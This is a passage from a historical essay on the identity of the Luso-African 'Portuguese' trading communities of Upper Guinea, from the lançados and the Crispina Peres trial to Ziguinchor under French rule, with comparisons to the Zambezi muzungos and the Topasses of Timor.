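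At Cacheu, the same parentage placed her among the *filhos da terra*, the "children of the land", a privileged group who married Portuguese officials. Her Bagnun connection probably helped her in business, since the Bagnun lived across the river and had long traded with the Portuguese there. With a Bagnun mother, a Portuguese father and a New Christian husband, she could call on three sets of connections. Havik writes about wives like her, who linked European and African kin.

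Green thinks her rank was the reason for her fall. He attributes the case to intrigue and envy among commercial rivals who wanted to get the better of her and her husband. The witness list partly supports him. Gomes and Vogado, both officials, were also prominent traders, so the man whose inspections began the case had a business in the same port. The Inquisition's power to deport anyone from Africa was always doubtful, and it could hardly have removed a woman of her standing without help from people in Cacheu who wanted her gone.

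If so, the Inquisition trial was partly a fight among the leading families, in a court that none of them controlled. They evidently knew what would alarm inquisitors and could describe an ordinary local habit as heresy when it suited them. One would expect a creole elite to know both worlds in this way. But the trial record comes from hostile witnesses, whose words the scribes did not take down exactly. It also concerns one exceptionally rich household, and families with less property to seize left no comparable record.

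### Prayers and rosaries

Peres's household mixed its practices in private. In La Courbe's account, the "Portuguese" of 1685 did so more publicly, praying to Allah or taking out their rosaries depending on the company they were in. Prosper Cultru published the account in 1913 as *Premier voyage du sieur de la Courbe fait à la coste d'Afrique*.

Lang reads this as a double attachment, which the traders' business required. A trader who offended Muslim suppliers would get no goods, and one who seemed to be a Muslim might lose the trust of a French or Portuguese captain. On this reading, the traders had two identities and used whichever one suited the people they were dealing with. That is closer to the view that they remained separate, or to a permanent halfway position, than to the view that they became a new people.

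La Courbe's account is weaker evidence of deliberate disguise than it first appears. If he watched these men pray to Allah, they were doing it in front of a European and were hardly hiding it from Europeans. If he did not, he was repeating what somebody told him, and his company competed with these traders. The men may have joined in whatever prayers were being said around them, as guests often do.

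Other traders on the same coast changed their behaviour without becoming a new people. *The Forgotten Diaspora* (2011), by Peter Mark and José da Silva Horta, studies New Christian merchants from Portugal who settled in Senegambia in the seventeenth century. The historian Miriam Bodian, reviewing the book, notes that these men lived openly as Jews, married or lived with women from African elites, and behaved as Catholics when they had to. They also kept in touch with the Jews of Amsterdam. They adopted Catholic manners for convenience and still considered themselves Jews.

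The "Portuguese" whom La Courbe met may have been just as sure that they were Catholics, or they may have seen no contradiction, like Peres with her healers. Praying with Muslims helped a man to trade, so he had a reason to do it whatever he believed. Peres consulted a djabakós even though it gave her rivals something to use against her. Her case is therefore much better evidence of a mixed religion that people actually held. La Courbe's report fits people switching between two old identities at least as well as it fits a new one.

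### How much the word can carry

Havik himself says that scholars do not agree on a definition of creolization. The word came from linguistics. Some writers use it only for the Caribbean islands, where Europeans and enslaved Africans built new societies on plantations, while others apply it to cultural mixing anywhere. Newitt treats creolization as a spectrum, from borrowed words and imported goods to the nearly complete adoption of another culture.

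At the weak end of this spectrum, almost everyone counts as creolized, including Almada's Beafada acquaintances who wore Portuguese clothes, the kings of Kongo, who took Christian names, and the white Santiago islanders who paid for divination. If all of these people were creolized, knowing that the lançados' descendants were too does not help us decide whether they had become a separate people.

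Some historians avoid the problem by using "Creole" only for the communities of the Atlantic islands, where creole languages emerged. Newitt thinks this is too narrow, because creolization was a process and not only a finished product. The restriction also seems inconsistent, because if a new language is the test, the towns where Kriol formed should count as Creole too.

Havik distinguishes Creole societies from cultural creolization. Cape Verde and São Tomé developed Creole societies, each with a settled population that had no other home. On the mainland he finds cultural creolization, in which people in and around the praças exchanged languages, customs and beliefs in many ways. Havik has done more than any other historian to describe the trading houses, so it is important that he does not claim they formed a Creole society like those on the islands.

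Havik also takes seriously a rival idea, which the anthropologist Jacqueline Knörr calls pidginization. People may build a shared culture for dealing with one another while keeping their own languages and institutions, just as speakers of a pidgin keep their mother tongues. A Pepel man who worked as a pilot at Cacheu could speak Kriol and answer to a Christian name in the town, then return to a village where he was simply Pepel. Havik suggests that the scattered evidence from the mainland may fit this idea better than the slow growth of a single new culture. It is hard to be sure, because there are few first-hand accounts and most of what survives from the early centuries reflects the views of officials and churchmen.

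Under a stricter test, a group would need children who grew up speaking its own language, recognised rules about who belonged, institutions that did not depend on outsiders, and a name for itself. The Kriston come close to passing. They had Kriol, a regular way of taking in newcomers, institutions of their own, and a name that distinguished them from their neighbours, even if many kept ties with the villages they came from.

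The merchant families meet less of the test. They had the language and the rules of descent, but they married men from outside in nearly every generation, depended on Kriston labour, and needed African permission to draw water for their towns. Sharing a language with their dependants did not make them one people either. Peres and the captives in the huts outside Cacheu may both have known Kriol, while the port shipped more than 3,000 slaves a year.

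Mark, who makes the strongest case that the "Portuguese" were a distinct group, also calls their identity extremely fluid, so his view is closer to Havik's than the labels suggest. Both describe families who kept some things, changed others and recruited widely, but they disagree over whether to call those families Portuguese.

Outsiders sometimes called these families creoles, as the Capuchins at Cacheu did in 1686, and people on the coast called them children of the land. The families still called themselves Portuguese, even after two centuries of African mothers. Most of them had never seen Portugal, people in Lisbon could not understand their language, and Portuguese inquisitors prosecuted their religion.

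## Whether they ever lived without a home society

When the inquisitors in Lisbon decided to try Crispina Peres, they ordered any agent or official of the Inquisition to seize her in the captaincy of Cacheu or wherever else she might be. Their warrant appears near the start of her file in Fontes Historiae Africanae. Peres can hardly have seen the court as a form of support, but people who had lost all contact with Portugal would have had nothing to fear from it.

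The three views of the settlers' identity differ first on whether the settlers ever lost contact with their home society. The view that African society absorbed the lançados because they were cut off requires evidence that they were cut off. If they instead stayed "Portuguese", the ships and priests from Santiago could explain why, but then the identity may have lasted only because outsiders sustained it. The third view depends least on outside support, since the trading houses of Cacheu recruited many of their own members, though their members also married newcomers. If outside support never stopped, this history is poor evidence of how any group manages without it.

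A home society provides several things, and a group can lose them at different times. The settlers needed imported goods, which made hosting them worthwhile. They needed new people to keep any recent family tie with Portugal. Law and protection would have secured their property and their lives. Recognition is vaguer, and means that people overseas accepted the settlers as their own. A king could recognize them without sending them anything.

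### The islands behind the coast

Many of the first lançados came to the mainland from Santiago, so for them the islands were the home society. Newitt's *Africa and the wider world* treats the islands as the crucial difference between the "Portuguese" and other merchants who traded in Africa. No African ruler controlled them, and Portugal did so only loosely. Traders from the coast could get supplies, raise capital and find ships there.

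Capital may have mattered most. A trader often had to give a king wine or cloth well before receiving hides or captives, and a man whose property the crown had declared forfeit could not easily borrow in Lisbon. A Santiago merchant who knew him might still have sent him a cargo on trust. This is conjecture for the 1520s, because such a loan would have been illegal and neither man had a reason to record it.

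The crown had granted the islands to captains who governed with a good deal of independence from Lisbon, which helps explain why the royal bans had so little effect. King Manuel's deposit scheme of 1520 also relied on a factor who lived among merchants with interests on the coast. Newitt mentions Cape Verdean customs documents that record boats arriving regularly from the mainland with small consignments of slaves. This would fit with men on shore collecting captives between visits, although the crown's own agents could have supplied some of them.

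Some fugitives from wars on the mainland took refuge on the islands, and islanders escaped drought by going to the mainland. Newitt's account covers a long stretch of coast over several centuries, so it does not prove that a particular lançado in 1530 could count on a passage out. It fits the years around 1590 better, when Sebastião Fernandes Cação, who lived on the mainland, could deliver his prisoners to Santiago.

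Havik dates Santiago's loss of control over the trade to the mid-seventeenth century, when the crown allowed merchants from Portugal and the mainland to bypass the islands. The *brancos da terra*, the islands' "local whites", then kept effective control of the archipelago with their own militias until the 1800s. Mainland traders probably lost little when Santiago's control of the trade ended, since ships from Portugal could now come straight to them. A priest from Santiago was still visiting the Gambia in the 1730s.

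### Beads, cloth and wine

The best evidence of who supplied whom comes from the account books of Manoel Batista Peres, João Batista Peres and António Nunes da Costa, three New Christian merchants who bought slaves on this coast between about 1615 and 1620. Newson (2012) used them in *Africans and Luso-Africans in the Portuguese Slave Trade*. The books are now among the Inquisition papers in the national archive in Lima.

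Beads, textiles and wine were the most important Portuguese imports, and Luso-Africans did most of the trading in them. Slaves reached the merchants a few at a time, sold by people of many different backgrounds, so the Luso-Africans had a stronger position as distributors of foreign goods than as sellers of captives. In 1616 they depended on visiting Portuguese merchants for much of what made them useful to their hosts.

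They did not depend on those merchants for food. The visitors had to buy it, and millet made up about 63 per cent of the provisions that Nunes da Costa obtained in an average year, with a range from 42 to 83 per cent. Newson also stresses that the trade was more complicated than an exchange of imports for slaves. It built on an African trade in local products that existed before European ships arrived.

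Luso-Africans had a share of that older trade too. Nunes da Costa gave some of his customers the title *senhor*, but five people without the title did more business with him than some of the senhores. Three of the five were women who dealt in beads and imported cloth, as the senhores did, and also in large amounts of kola. Lançados and other Luso-Africans carried kola up the coast in sailing vessels large enough to cope with the ocean currents, and they undercut the Beafada merchants who had taken it overland. If every European ship had stopped coming, the kola trade could have continued for as long as the traders could keep their vessels afloat.

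The merchants reckoned in *panos*, lengths of cotton cloth that people on this coast used as money. João Batista Peres's accounts and will give an idea of what things were worth:

| Item | Value in panos |
|---|---|
| A slave, as a unit of account | 150 |
| A sailor's pay for a voyage to the Rio Grande | 50 |
| A sailor's pay for an expedition to Sierra Leone | 40 to 70 |
| A pilot's pay for a return journey | 120 |
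| Cotton and cloth left to Susana, the mother of two of his children | 125 |
| Money left to his four children | 2,000 |

On one voyage to Sierra Leone, a sailor could earn between a quarter and a half of the accounting value of a slave. The children's legacy was worth about thirteen slaves.

Some of the goods that came through Portugal were made elsewhere. The cloth João left to Susana came from Rouen in France, and the iron that the Joala settlers sent south came from French and English ships. Newson suggests that Portuguese traders generally had poor access to iron. A settler who fell out with the authorities in Lisbon could buy directly from the French, and many did. Goods were therefore the easiest kind of support to replace. But a foreign captain was a customer, and he had no obligation to the settler if he found a better port the following year.

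The account books list only people who dealt with the three Portuguese merchants who kept them, so a settler who sold only to the Dutch would not appear. The books also begin a generation after the crown had allowed a settlement at Cacheu, so they don't show what reached an outlawed lançado in 1530.

### Newcomers and a sick man's will

Newitt estimates, in what he calls very approximate guesswork, that perhaps 700,000 people left Portugal between 1400 and 1640. Very few of them settled on this coast. Even if all 1,500 residents of early seventeenth-century Cacheu had been Portuguese emigrants, they would have made up only about 0.2 per cent of that total, and most of the residents had not come from Portugal. According to the British Academy edition of Peres's trial in the 1660s, almost every witness whose evidence it annotates was a native of Africa. Witnesses are not a random sample of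 a town, but inquisitors had no reason to avoid Portuguese ones.

A man could add to the community's European ancestry without settling in it. João Batista Peres drew up his will while ill on 12 January 1617. In it he acknowledged two daughters by Susana and two sons by a woman named Vitória. He declared Susana and her daughters free, so they had presumably been slaves, and he left Susana the house she lived in. Vitória was to go to Portugal with the boys. He divided 1,000 cruzados, equivalent to the 2,000 panos in the table, among all four children.

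The Portuguese merchant's daughters would apparently have grown up on the coast with some property, while his sons grew up in Portugal. One will cannot show how common this was. But it suggests how such families could form in a busy port without anybody planning to emigrate, and it shows a merchant sending to Portugal the children who might otherwise have taken over his trade in Guinea. The arrival of new people also depended on shipping, because merchants like João came for the slave trade and would have stopped coming without it.

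### Cacheu under the king

The crown began to offer the settlers law and protection much later. According to Lang, it let them found a village on the river at Cacheu in 1588, made the village a *vila*, or chartered town, in 1605, and gave it its own captain by 1615. The fort still standing there dates from 1641.

At each step the crown was catching up with what the settlers had already done. They were living on the river before 1588. They had artillery and a fort when the Buramos attacked in 1590, a quarter of a century before they had a captain. Almada mentioned the fort in 1594, so the structure of 1641 must have replaced or supplemented it. Portugal had broken away from Spain only the year before, after sixty years under the same kings, and the new king may have wanted to secure a port where the Spanish were used to buying slaves.

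The king's aim had probably not changed much since 1520. Manuel I had tried to protect his revenue by keeping men off the coast. His successors let the men stay and gathered them in a place where an official could watch the ships and collect duties. Settlers who wanted to avoid the official traded elsewhere.

Moving behind a fort also cost the settlers money, as Almada's remark about higher slave prices shows. A settler who lodged alone with a noble had low prices and his host's protection. When he moved, the fort's walls protected him instead, but he lost the low prices.

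Almada gave no figures, and other causes were also raising prices at the time. Mark points out in *Local African Responses to the Early Slave Trade in Upper Guinea* that by the 1580s traders were buying several thousand Africans a year and taking them to the Cape Verde islands, Europe and increasingly the Americas. Demand on that scale would have raised the price of captives wherever the buyers lived. Almada complained of high prices on the Gambia too, where the settlers had no such fort. The move to the fort can therefore explain only part of the increase at Cacheu, and nobody can say how much.

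Still, the direction of the effect is believable, because Almada had also complained about the hosts and did not romanticize the old arrangement. The settlers evidently thought the fort was worth the extra cost, because they stayed behind it after 1590.

They could afford it only because ships kept calling. A settler who paid more for captives had to recover the money from a ship's captain, and without ships the fort would have protected goods that nobody was coming to buy. In the 1590s the settlers' separate life at Cacheu depended far more on overseas trade than on the king, whose captain had not yet arrived.

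### The captain in Farim

Seventy years after the first captain took office, the leading families were prepared to do without a captain. Bibiana Vaz was the widow of Ambrósio Gomes, one of the officials who had testified in the Peres case. In 1684 she, her younger brother and their allies seized the captain of Cacheu, José Gonçalves de Oliveira, and held him for more than a year at Farim, a trading town upriver. They objected to the crown's restrictions on their trade and wanted to keep selling to foreign ships.

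The charges that followed fit this quarrel. According to Face2Face Africa's *Bibiana Vuz de França*, a short popular biography, the authorities accused her of rebellion, trading with foreigners and tax evasion, and imprisoned her in the Cape Verde islands with her brother and another conspirator. She then obtained a royal pardon and her brother's release, the authorities dropped all charges, and the crown once more considered her loyal. The biography attributes this to her power and influence, which is plausible because the crown had little to gain from ruining a trader on whom much of the port's business depended, particularly when foreign ships were waiting to deal with whoever replaced her.

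For about a year, then, a "Portuguese" town had held the king's representative prisoner and survived. This is the clearest case of settlers rejecting Portuguese authority, but it is weak evidence about living without a home society, because a year is short and the rebels were counting on foreign ships to bring whatever Portuguese ships did not. Her pardon shows that the king still claimed her as his subject, when he could have stopped doing so without losing anything. It does not prove that she still felt Portuguese, because most prisoners would accept a pardon from anybody.

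The king's law often threatened families like hers more than it protected them. Within about twenty-five years, Portuguese authorities took away two of the richest women in Cacheu, one to Lisbon and the other to the islands. But a captain could not make the Pepel open the path to the town's drinking water.

### Recognition, and a home in Amsterdam

The Portuguese seem to have still thought of the tangomãos as their own people, though lost ones. Lang notes that some modern Portuguese dictionaries list *tangomão* as an old-fashioned word for a man who dies away from his homeland or in exile, a definition that fits a countryman better than a foreigner. The definition is late and proves nothing about any individual, but it is consistent with João Barbosa's complaint in 1600, in which he treated the tangomãos as disloyal countrymen.

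New Christians had more reason than other settlers to look for recognition elsewhere. In the early seventeenth century some of them found it in Amsterdam, where Portuguese Jews could practise their religion openly. Mark and Horta's *The Forgotten Diaspora* describes their communities on the Petite Côte, the Senegalese coast south of Cape Verde. The main ones were at Joal and Porto de Ale, which Almada called Joala and Ale. The Amsterdam congregation sent them a rabbi.

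*The Jews of Senegal, West Africa*, an article on the Jewish educational website Aish, gives some details of their religious life. Each town had a synagogue. Men who had grown up Catholic were circumcised and took Hebrew names, and the communities slaughtered animals according to Jewish law. Some members went to Amsterdam to study and came back to teach the others, or at least to live as better-informed Jews. Their Torahs also came from Europe.

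Amsterdam could not protect the Jews in Senegal. Portugal and Spain had the same king until 1640, and the Inquisition was active in both countries. The Jews' safety depended on the local African rulers, as the lançados' safety always had. Aish reports that one ruler told people who wanted to attack the Jews that anyone who caused disorder in his country would lose his head, and that if they wanted a war they could fight it at sea. Sephardic Genealogy's *Sephardic Jews of Senegal*, a web account for family historians, notes that the same men could not have lived openly as Jews three hundred miles away on the Cape Verde islands, because Portugal ruled there.

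Portuguese institutions did pursue the Jews of the two towns. Mark and Horta list proceedings against them from 1611 to 1643, so officials were still dealing with the matter after the communities had faded. Peres was a Catholic with powerful relatives, but the Inquisition took her from Cacheu, where the king had a captain. The Jews of Porto de Ale had openly left the Church, yet African rulers kept the inquisitors away from them. For anyone with a reason to fear Portuguese law, an African host gave much better protection than the home society did.

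These men did not exchange one home society for another all at once. They were Portuguese by language and family, and they traded partly through Portuguese networks. They got religious recognition, teachers and commercial partners from Amsterdam. The connection also gave them a way to leave, and some moved to the Netherlands around 1620. *African blacks and Mulattos in the 17th-Century Amsterdam Portuguese Jewish community* (Elazar-DeMota, 2019) includes West Africa among the places that community's members came from.

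Sephardic Genealogy estimates that the open Jewish communities lasted about a generation. Commercial trouble played a part, since their leader, Jacob Peregrino, had led a disastrous trading expedition in 1612. A strong home society can keep a settlement supplied, but it also gives settlers somewhere to go, which probably shortened these communities' stay. A lançado of 1520, whose own king had outlawed him, had fewer places to go and was more likely to die on the coast and leave his children there.

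### What would settle the point

On the present evidence, the settlers lived without their king's law and protection for at most about seventy years, from the order of 1518 until the crown let them build a village in 1588. The period may have been shorter, because the crown had stopped prosecuting them some time before 1588. There is no evidence that ships or newcomers ever stopped coming. During those years the settlers probably received goods from Santiago and from foreigners, along with a few new men, while the crown recognized them only as subjects to be punished. They probably still had a home society, though it was weak and hostile.

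Records from that period would help most. If the factor on Santiago kept a ledger of the deposits required by the order of 1520, the unreturned deposits would give an approximate yearly count of the men who stayed. A merchant's account book from the 1540s, like those Newson found from the 1610s, would show whether lançados could still get wine and beads from Santiago when it was illegal for them to be on the coast.

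Archaeologists could look for the same goods in villages where nobles lodged traders. Imported beads and pottery in datable layers would show whether supplies were steady or came only in certain years. Geneticists could help determine whether European fathers kept arriving. Each generation breaks up inherited stretches of DNA, so European ancestry that arrived entirely in the sixteenth century would now survive in shorter pieces than ancestry that kept arriving. Historians would still need a witness's account to learn what the children called themselves.

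The best test would be a settlement that no ships visited for two or three generations and that a literate traveller then described. The closest case is the Casamance, where war closed the river's mouth to ships for a generation, but traders found another way in by the São Domingos.

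## What became of their communities, and of similar groups elsewhere

A French report from 1908 on the school in Ziguinchor, a Casamance port that Portugal had ceded to France twenty-two years earlier, includes a complaint that a few inhabitants still said they were Portuguese. *Education et identité des « Portugais » en Casamance XIXè-début XXè* (Labrune-Badiane 2009) quotes the report from the Senegalese archives. It may be the latest dated record of anyone on this coast claiming to be Portuguese, nearly four centuries after King Manuel complained of the men who were staying there. In the other places where lançados and their descendants had traded, the name "Portuguese" disappeared from the record earlier, and people seldom noted when.

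### The Petite Côte, the Gambia and Sierra Leone

On the Petite Côte, only the Jewish traders, whose open communities lasted about a generation, have a clear ending. The Catholic families there are much harder to trace. Mark names the Petite Côte as the northern end of the chain of trading centres where people called themselves "Portuguese". From the late eighteenth century, according to Labrune-Badiane, the French and British gradually displaced the Portuguese and Luso-African trading networks throughout the region. A family that had lived by dealing between Serer sellers and foreign captains would then have had little left to do, as Curtin's theory of brokers predicts. It is unknown what such families came to call themselves, or whether their links with Santiago had already lapsed by then.

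The evidence for the Gambia is better, but it doesn't give a more precise date. The priest from Santiago was still visiting when Moore left the river in 1735, so outside contact had not ended by then. Mark traces "Portuguese" identity on the coast as a whole into the early nineteenth century. By the time Britain and France fixed the border between the Gambia and Senegal in 1889, the trade in captives that had helped make Voss rich was over. His neighbours' great-grandchildren may have become Mandinga, or moved to a town such as Ziguinchor where more people lived as they did. This is a guess, and testing it would require a family that appears in the records under both names.

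In Sierra Leone, some people still called themselves "Portuguese" in the 1780s. John Mathews, an Englishman who published an account of his voyage there in 1788, thought this odd. The British had just begun to settle freed slaves on the same coast, around what became Freetown. The descendants of these settlers, the Krio, were Christians who spoke a creole based on English. A "Portuguese" family that wanted to stand apart from its neighbours could now join a larger group backed by a colonial government. Families joining the Krio would explain why the old name faded, but the opportunity alone does not prove that any did.

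### Ziguinchor under the French

The Portuguese founded Ziguinchor in 1645 and put it under the authority of Cacheu. Captives, who made up most of the population, lived in one quarter, and free people, chiefly Luso-Africans and often slave-owners, lived in the other. Support from Portugal dwindled long before the French arrived. Luso-Africans took over the command and the garrison from the end of the eighteenth century, and the historian Christian Roche, quoted by Labrune-Badiane, writes that nobody from Portugal had governed the town directly for generations. Visiting priests baptised the children and left within days.

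Honório Barreto tried to reverse this. His parents came from leading families of Ziguinchor and Cacheu. He studied in Portugal, then became captain of Cacheu and governor of Bissau. In 1844, as a private merchant, he bought about ten plots of land in the Casamance and gave them to Portugal to keep the French and British out. The next year he asked Lisbon to teach trades to the young grumetes of Ziguinchor, and a minister offered to take a dozen boys. In 1848 he proposed a church and a payment to the vicar of 800 réis for each pupil given primary schooling, but received neither. By then Barreto, a Luso-African, was more eager to defend Portugal's claim than the Portuguese government was. Portugal gave up Ziguinchor in a treaty signed on 12 May 1886.

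According to the mission's annals, the people of the "Portuguese" village called themselves whites and the Diola (Jola) savages. When asked why, they answered that a Diola wore only a loincloth, whereas a Portuguese wore trousers. Labrune-Badiane explains that "white" here meant Christian and free. The French rejected this usage and insisted that the Luso-Africans were Africans. Labrune-Badiane argues that the French needed to do this because a population with its own European ancestry was harder to assimilate and govern.

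They relied on schooling. In 1888 the provisional administrator, Galibert, obliged the leading families to send their children to the Catholic mission school, where one priest taught about forty of them. He reported that year that the only person in town who could read had grown up on Gorée, the French island off Cape Verde. He was probably exaggerating, since the claim made French rule look necessary. The missionaries found parents who were proud to call themselves Christians and would have practised their religion more or less fully if it had not required them to give up having several wives.

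Officials were still unhappy with the results fifteen years later. In a 1903 report, they complained that the "young Portuguese" knew little French. According to a report of 1910–11, the girls spoke and heard only Portuguese creole at home, in church and at catechism. Yet the families used French schooling to keep their position without becoming French. "Portuguese" children were the largest group at the school, at 39 per cent of pupils in 1914, and many later found work in commerce or the administration.

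In October 1914 the local administrator wrote that the "Portuguese" Catholics had not shared the patriotic feeling that other groups showed at the outbreak of war. A 1915 report called them turbulent and aggressive. Both reports are hostile, and calling people in Ziguinchor "Portuguese" was a convenient way to explain why they resented being governed. But a French official had no reason to invent the name, since he had reason to want it to disappear.

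Labrune-Badiane thinks that French rule made the claim more important. The families had run the town for two centuries, and being "Portuguese" now gave them a title to it older than the French one. This fits the dates, since the most insistent assertions come from the decades after Portugal had gone. It also means that we cannot tell from the evidence of 1908 how often people had used the name when nobody was challenging it.

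The "Portuguese" of the Casamance lost their social position before the name fell out of use. The French recruited mainly Wolof auxiliaries to govern the region, which kept the "Portuguese" out of the key posts. From the 1930s, and especially after 1945, schooling spread to the countryside and produced rivals to the old elite. Creole families still had influence in Ziguinchor for a time. Jules Charles Bernard, who was of French and Portuguese descent, became the town's first elected mayor in 1956, and Etienne Carvalho, a Creole from an old Ziguinchor family, became mayor in 1966. From the 1970s Wolof gradually replaced Kriol as the language of the streets. In the early 1980s a group of mostly Creole professionals organised a carnival that recalled the town's Portuguese past.

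Their descendants now call themselves *Créoles* rather than Portuguese. According to Labrune-Badiane, they gave up the older name because it no longer helped them join a trading network or deal with a colonial governor in independent Senegal. This supports the sceptic's view that people used the name for its advantages. Still, when those advantages ended, the families did not simply become Diola or Wolof. They chose another name of their own, one that described what they had long been.

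### Cacheu, Bissau and the colonial state

Portugal stayed at Cacheu and Bissau. After the liberal reforms of the 1830s it brought the praças under a colonial administration, which ended the trading lineages' autonomy. According to Havik, officials at first needed the families because Portugal was competing with other European states for African territory, and people with land, kin and clients on the rivers could help to secure it. Officials therefore expected the families to support Portugal, but they also encroached on the ties with African societies that made the families useful.

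Portuguese law then began to restrict their rights. Portugal had given Cape Verdeans citizenship in 1822, but withdrew it from all but people of Portuguese descent in 1838 and restored it only in 1947. On the mainland it introduced the *indigenato* in the 1870s, a separate legal status for "natives" that exposed them to forced labour. Reforms of 1926 and 1927 left most Africans in Guinea without civil or political rights until 1961. As the army and the administration extended their control in the early twentieth century, access to jobs, land, inheritance, commerce and schooling came to depend on a person's connections with Portugal itself. A gan had once been free to take in anyone, but its members' rights now depended on how officials classified them.

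Ideas about race had changed for reasons that had little to do with Guinea. According to *Africa and the wider world*, British campaigners against Portugal's claims in Africa portrayed its creoles as degenerate slavers and blamed this on racial mixture. Portuguese politicians responded by copying British racial policy. In Angola and Mozambique, they replaced creole office-holders with men from Portugal who had no African ancestry. In Guinea, Havik reports, Cape Verdean Creoles had better access to administration and trade than the free townspeople, who resented them for it.

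The old families did not die out. Havik cites a finding that in the 1950s two-thirds of the people whom the state classed as "civilised" in Guinea had African mothers, and the remaining third came from Cape Verde. But "Portuguese" had become a legal status that a clerk could grant or refuse, whereas in Crispina Peres's time a family could claim it by the way it lived. Nobody can say what year the older meaning died out, because the word itself stayed in daily use until Portugal left in 1974. Of the names that people in the old towns had given themselves, "Kriston" was the one that lasted.

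Outside contact had therefore weakened first at Ziguinchor, where the name lasted, and grown stronger at Cacheu, where the lineages lost their power. This doesn't fit the expectation that a group dissolves when its home society withdraws. The families of Cacheu had lived for two centuries under a king too weak to control them, and they did not survive as a ruling group under a government strong enough to do so.

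### Male lineages

Geneticists can trace male-line ancestry across many generations because a Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, while the share of overall ancestry from any one forebear halves with each generation. A man alive today could carry nearly the same Y chromosome as a sailor who stayed ashore in 1520. Researchers sort Y chromosomes into haplogroups, sets of male lines that share an old mutation.

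*The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde* reports results for 431 men from the islands. The most common haplogroup was R1b1b2, which 42.7 per cent of them carried. It is also the most common in Europe, and 59 to 66 per cent of men in Spain and Portugal carry it. E1b1a, which is typical of sub-Saharan Africa, accounted for 18.8 per cent. If the European settlers carried R1b1b2 at the Iberian rate, roughly 65 to 72 per cent of the islands' male lines came from Europe (42.7 divided by 66 and by 59). The true figure could be some way off, because a few early settlers with many sons would have distorted the proportions.

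The X chromosome, which men get from their mothers, shows the reverse pattern. Among 210 of the islanders, African ancestry on the X chromosome averaged 76 per cent on Santiago and between 62 and 70 per cent on five other islands, significantly higher than on the chromosomes that both parents pass on equally. The difference arose because most of the mixing was between European men and African women.

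On the mainland, Rosa, Ornelas and colleagues sampled men from several ethnic groups for *Y-chromosomal diversity in the population of Guinea-Bissau* (2007). The main haplogroup was E3a*-M2, an older name for a lineage in the same African branch as E1b1a. It reached 82.2 per cent among the Mandenka, the Mandinga of the older sources. The researchers' diversity index was 0.470, so two men picked at random had a slightly less than even chance of belonging to different haplogroups.

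These results fit the absorption view, but they would look much the same if it were wrong, because the settlers were few compared with their neighbours. If one man in 500 in the region descended from a lançado through an unbroken line of fathers, a sample of 300 men would have about a 55 per cent chance of including none of these descendants. The study also grouped men by the country's ethnic groups, whereas a test of the Luso-Africans would need to sample the old trading families of Cacheu, Geba and Ziguinchor.

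Even a perfect genetic survey could not show what anyone called himself. A settler might have had two sons, one who took over his boats and kept calling himself "Portuguese", and another who grew up with his mother's brothers and became a Beafada farmer. Their male-line descendants would have the same Y chromosome. Most male lines on Cape Verde probably came from Europe, but its people today regard themselves as Cape Verdeans.

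### The estate-holders of the Zambezi

Portuguese settlers and traders founded similar communities on the other side of Africa. From the 1570s a class of *muzungos* dominated the lower Zambezi valley, in what is now Mozambique. Its leading members held large estates called *prazos* under titles from the Portuguese crown. Newitt, in *The portuguese muzungos and the Zambesi wars*, describes them as linked to Portugal by faith and status but often very African in their way of life and thinking.

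They had more outside contact than the lançados. Portuguese governors gave them land, rank and office, priests baptized them, and ships brought firearms and trade goods. In Newitt's view, this tie with a "shadowy government" was too valuable for them to break. New men also kept arriving, from India as well as Portugal. A 1760s survey of the leading Portuguese families listed 39 heads of household, of whom 20 were Portuguese, 11 Indian, 7 of mixed descent and 1 Chinese.

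The survey also recorded 29 marriages, none of them to an African woman. In 21, at least one partner was of mixed descent. These records make the families look more closed than they were, because few immigrants brought wives and few kept to one woman. Newitt writes that the faces of the most powerful families grew darker with each generation, and that the African women of their households increasingly shaped how the children thought. By the nineteenth century he can name only one leading muzungo with known European ancestry. The absorption view would predict these changes, but the families remained distinct and powerful for another two or three generations.

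Their arms explain much of that. Each estate-holder had an army of slave soldiers, the Chikunda, and for a long time the region had no other serious military force. In the early nineteenth century, famine, the growing slave trade and invasions by the Ngoni, a people from the south, drove many lesser muzungos away, and power passed to a handful of families. These families built stockades of green stakes that took root and became walls of living trees, some as much as a mile around. Between 1840 and 1902 they fought one another, African kingdoms and Portugal. Portuguese forces suffered about a dozen disasters at these stockades and stormed only one, Massangano, in November 1888.

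By that stage the families were ruling like African chiefs. They appointed headmen, levied tribute and performed rituals, and spirit mediums influenced their councils. Portugal had weakened their attachment to it by turning against the slave trade under British pressure, but they still bargained with it, as they did with other powers. Newitt notes that every one of the families tried collaboration at some point.

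The muzungos survived the defeat in 1902 of the last Pereira chief, head of one of their leading families. Companies that had taken over the prazos found it easier to sublet them to muzungos, who collected taxes and recruited labour much as before. The muzungos' real decline came after the First World War, when the companies began running their own administrations. By then they had lasted about 350 years, and, as in Guinea, colonial administration ended their power.

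Their slave soldiers, the Chikunda, were more successful at keeping a name. Isaacman's *The Origin, Formation and Early History of the Chikunda* shows that they came from more than twenty ethnic groups and, over several generations, put aside differences of history, language and culture to become one people. Many fled when the estates broke up in the mid-nineteenth century. Isaacman's *Chikunda Transfrontiersmen and Transnational Migrations in Pre-Colonial South Central Africa* (2000) traces some to existing communities in the interior and others to independent settlements outside Portuguese control. The Chikunda are therefore an example both of absorption and of the formation of a new people. Like the Kriston, they began as followers of "Portuguese" families and outlasted their patrons.

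### The "Black Portuguese" of Timor and Flores

A population known as Topasses or "Black Portuguese" grew up around the sandalwood trade in the islands east of Java. It formed on the island of Solor in the late sixteenth century, moved to Larantuka on eastern Flores, and settled on the north coast of Timor from the mid-seventeenth century. According to *Colonial or indigenous rule?* (Hägerdal 2007), the name Topass probably comes from an Indian word for a bilingual person or interpreter, which is also the meaning Lang proposes for tangomão.

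Membership in the Topasses rarely depended on descent. In 1659 a Dutch official counted about 300 of them on Timor and described the great majority as "blacks with shotguns". People joined by learning Portuguese, taking up a trade such as soldiering, becoming Catholic and dressing as the Topasses did. The Dutch called them "hanging trousers". Recruits included prisoners from India and deserters from the Dutch East India Company, Portugal's rival, who kept joining until 1730. One of the two ruling families, the Hornays, descended from a northern European, and the other, the Da Costas, from a Filipino.

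Portugal had very little to do with this. Its government in Asia, based at Goa, had no governor in these islands before 1702, and the Topasses chose their own captains. After a governor came, they fought him and his successors for much of the century, and in 1769 they drove the governor from his seat on Timor's north coast. Their outside contacts were mainly merchants from Macau, who bought their sandalwood, and Dominican friars, who served as their priests and occasionally led their troops. *The ‘informal Portuguese empire’ and the Topasses in the Solor archipelago* (2010) treats them as part of a "shadow" empire that survived the decline of the official one, and stresses that they could draw on both Catholic and Timorese spiritual authority.

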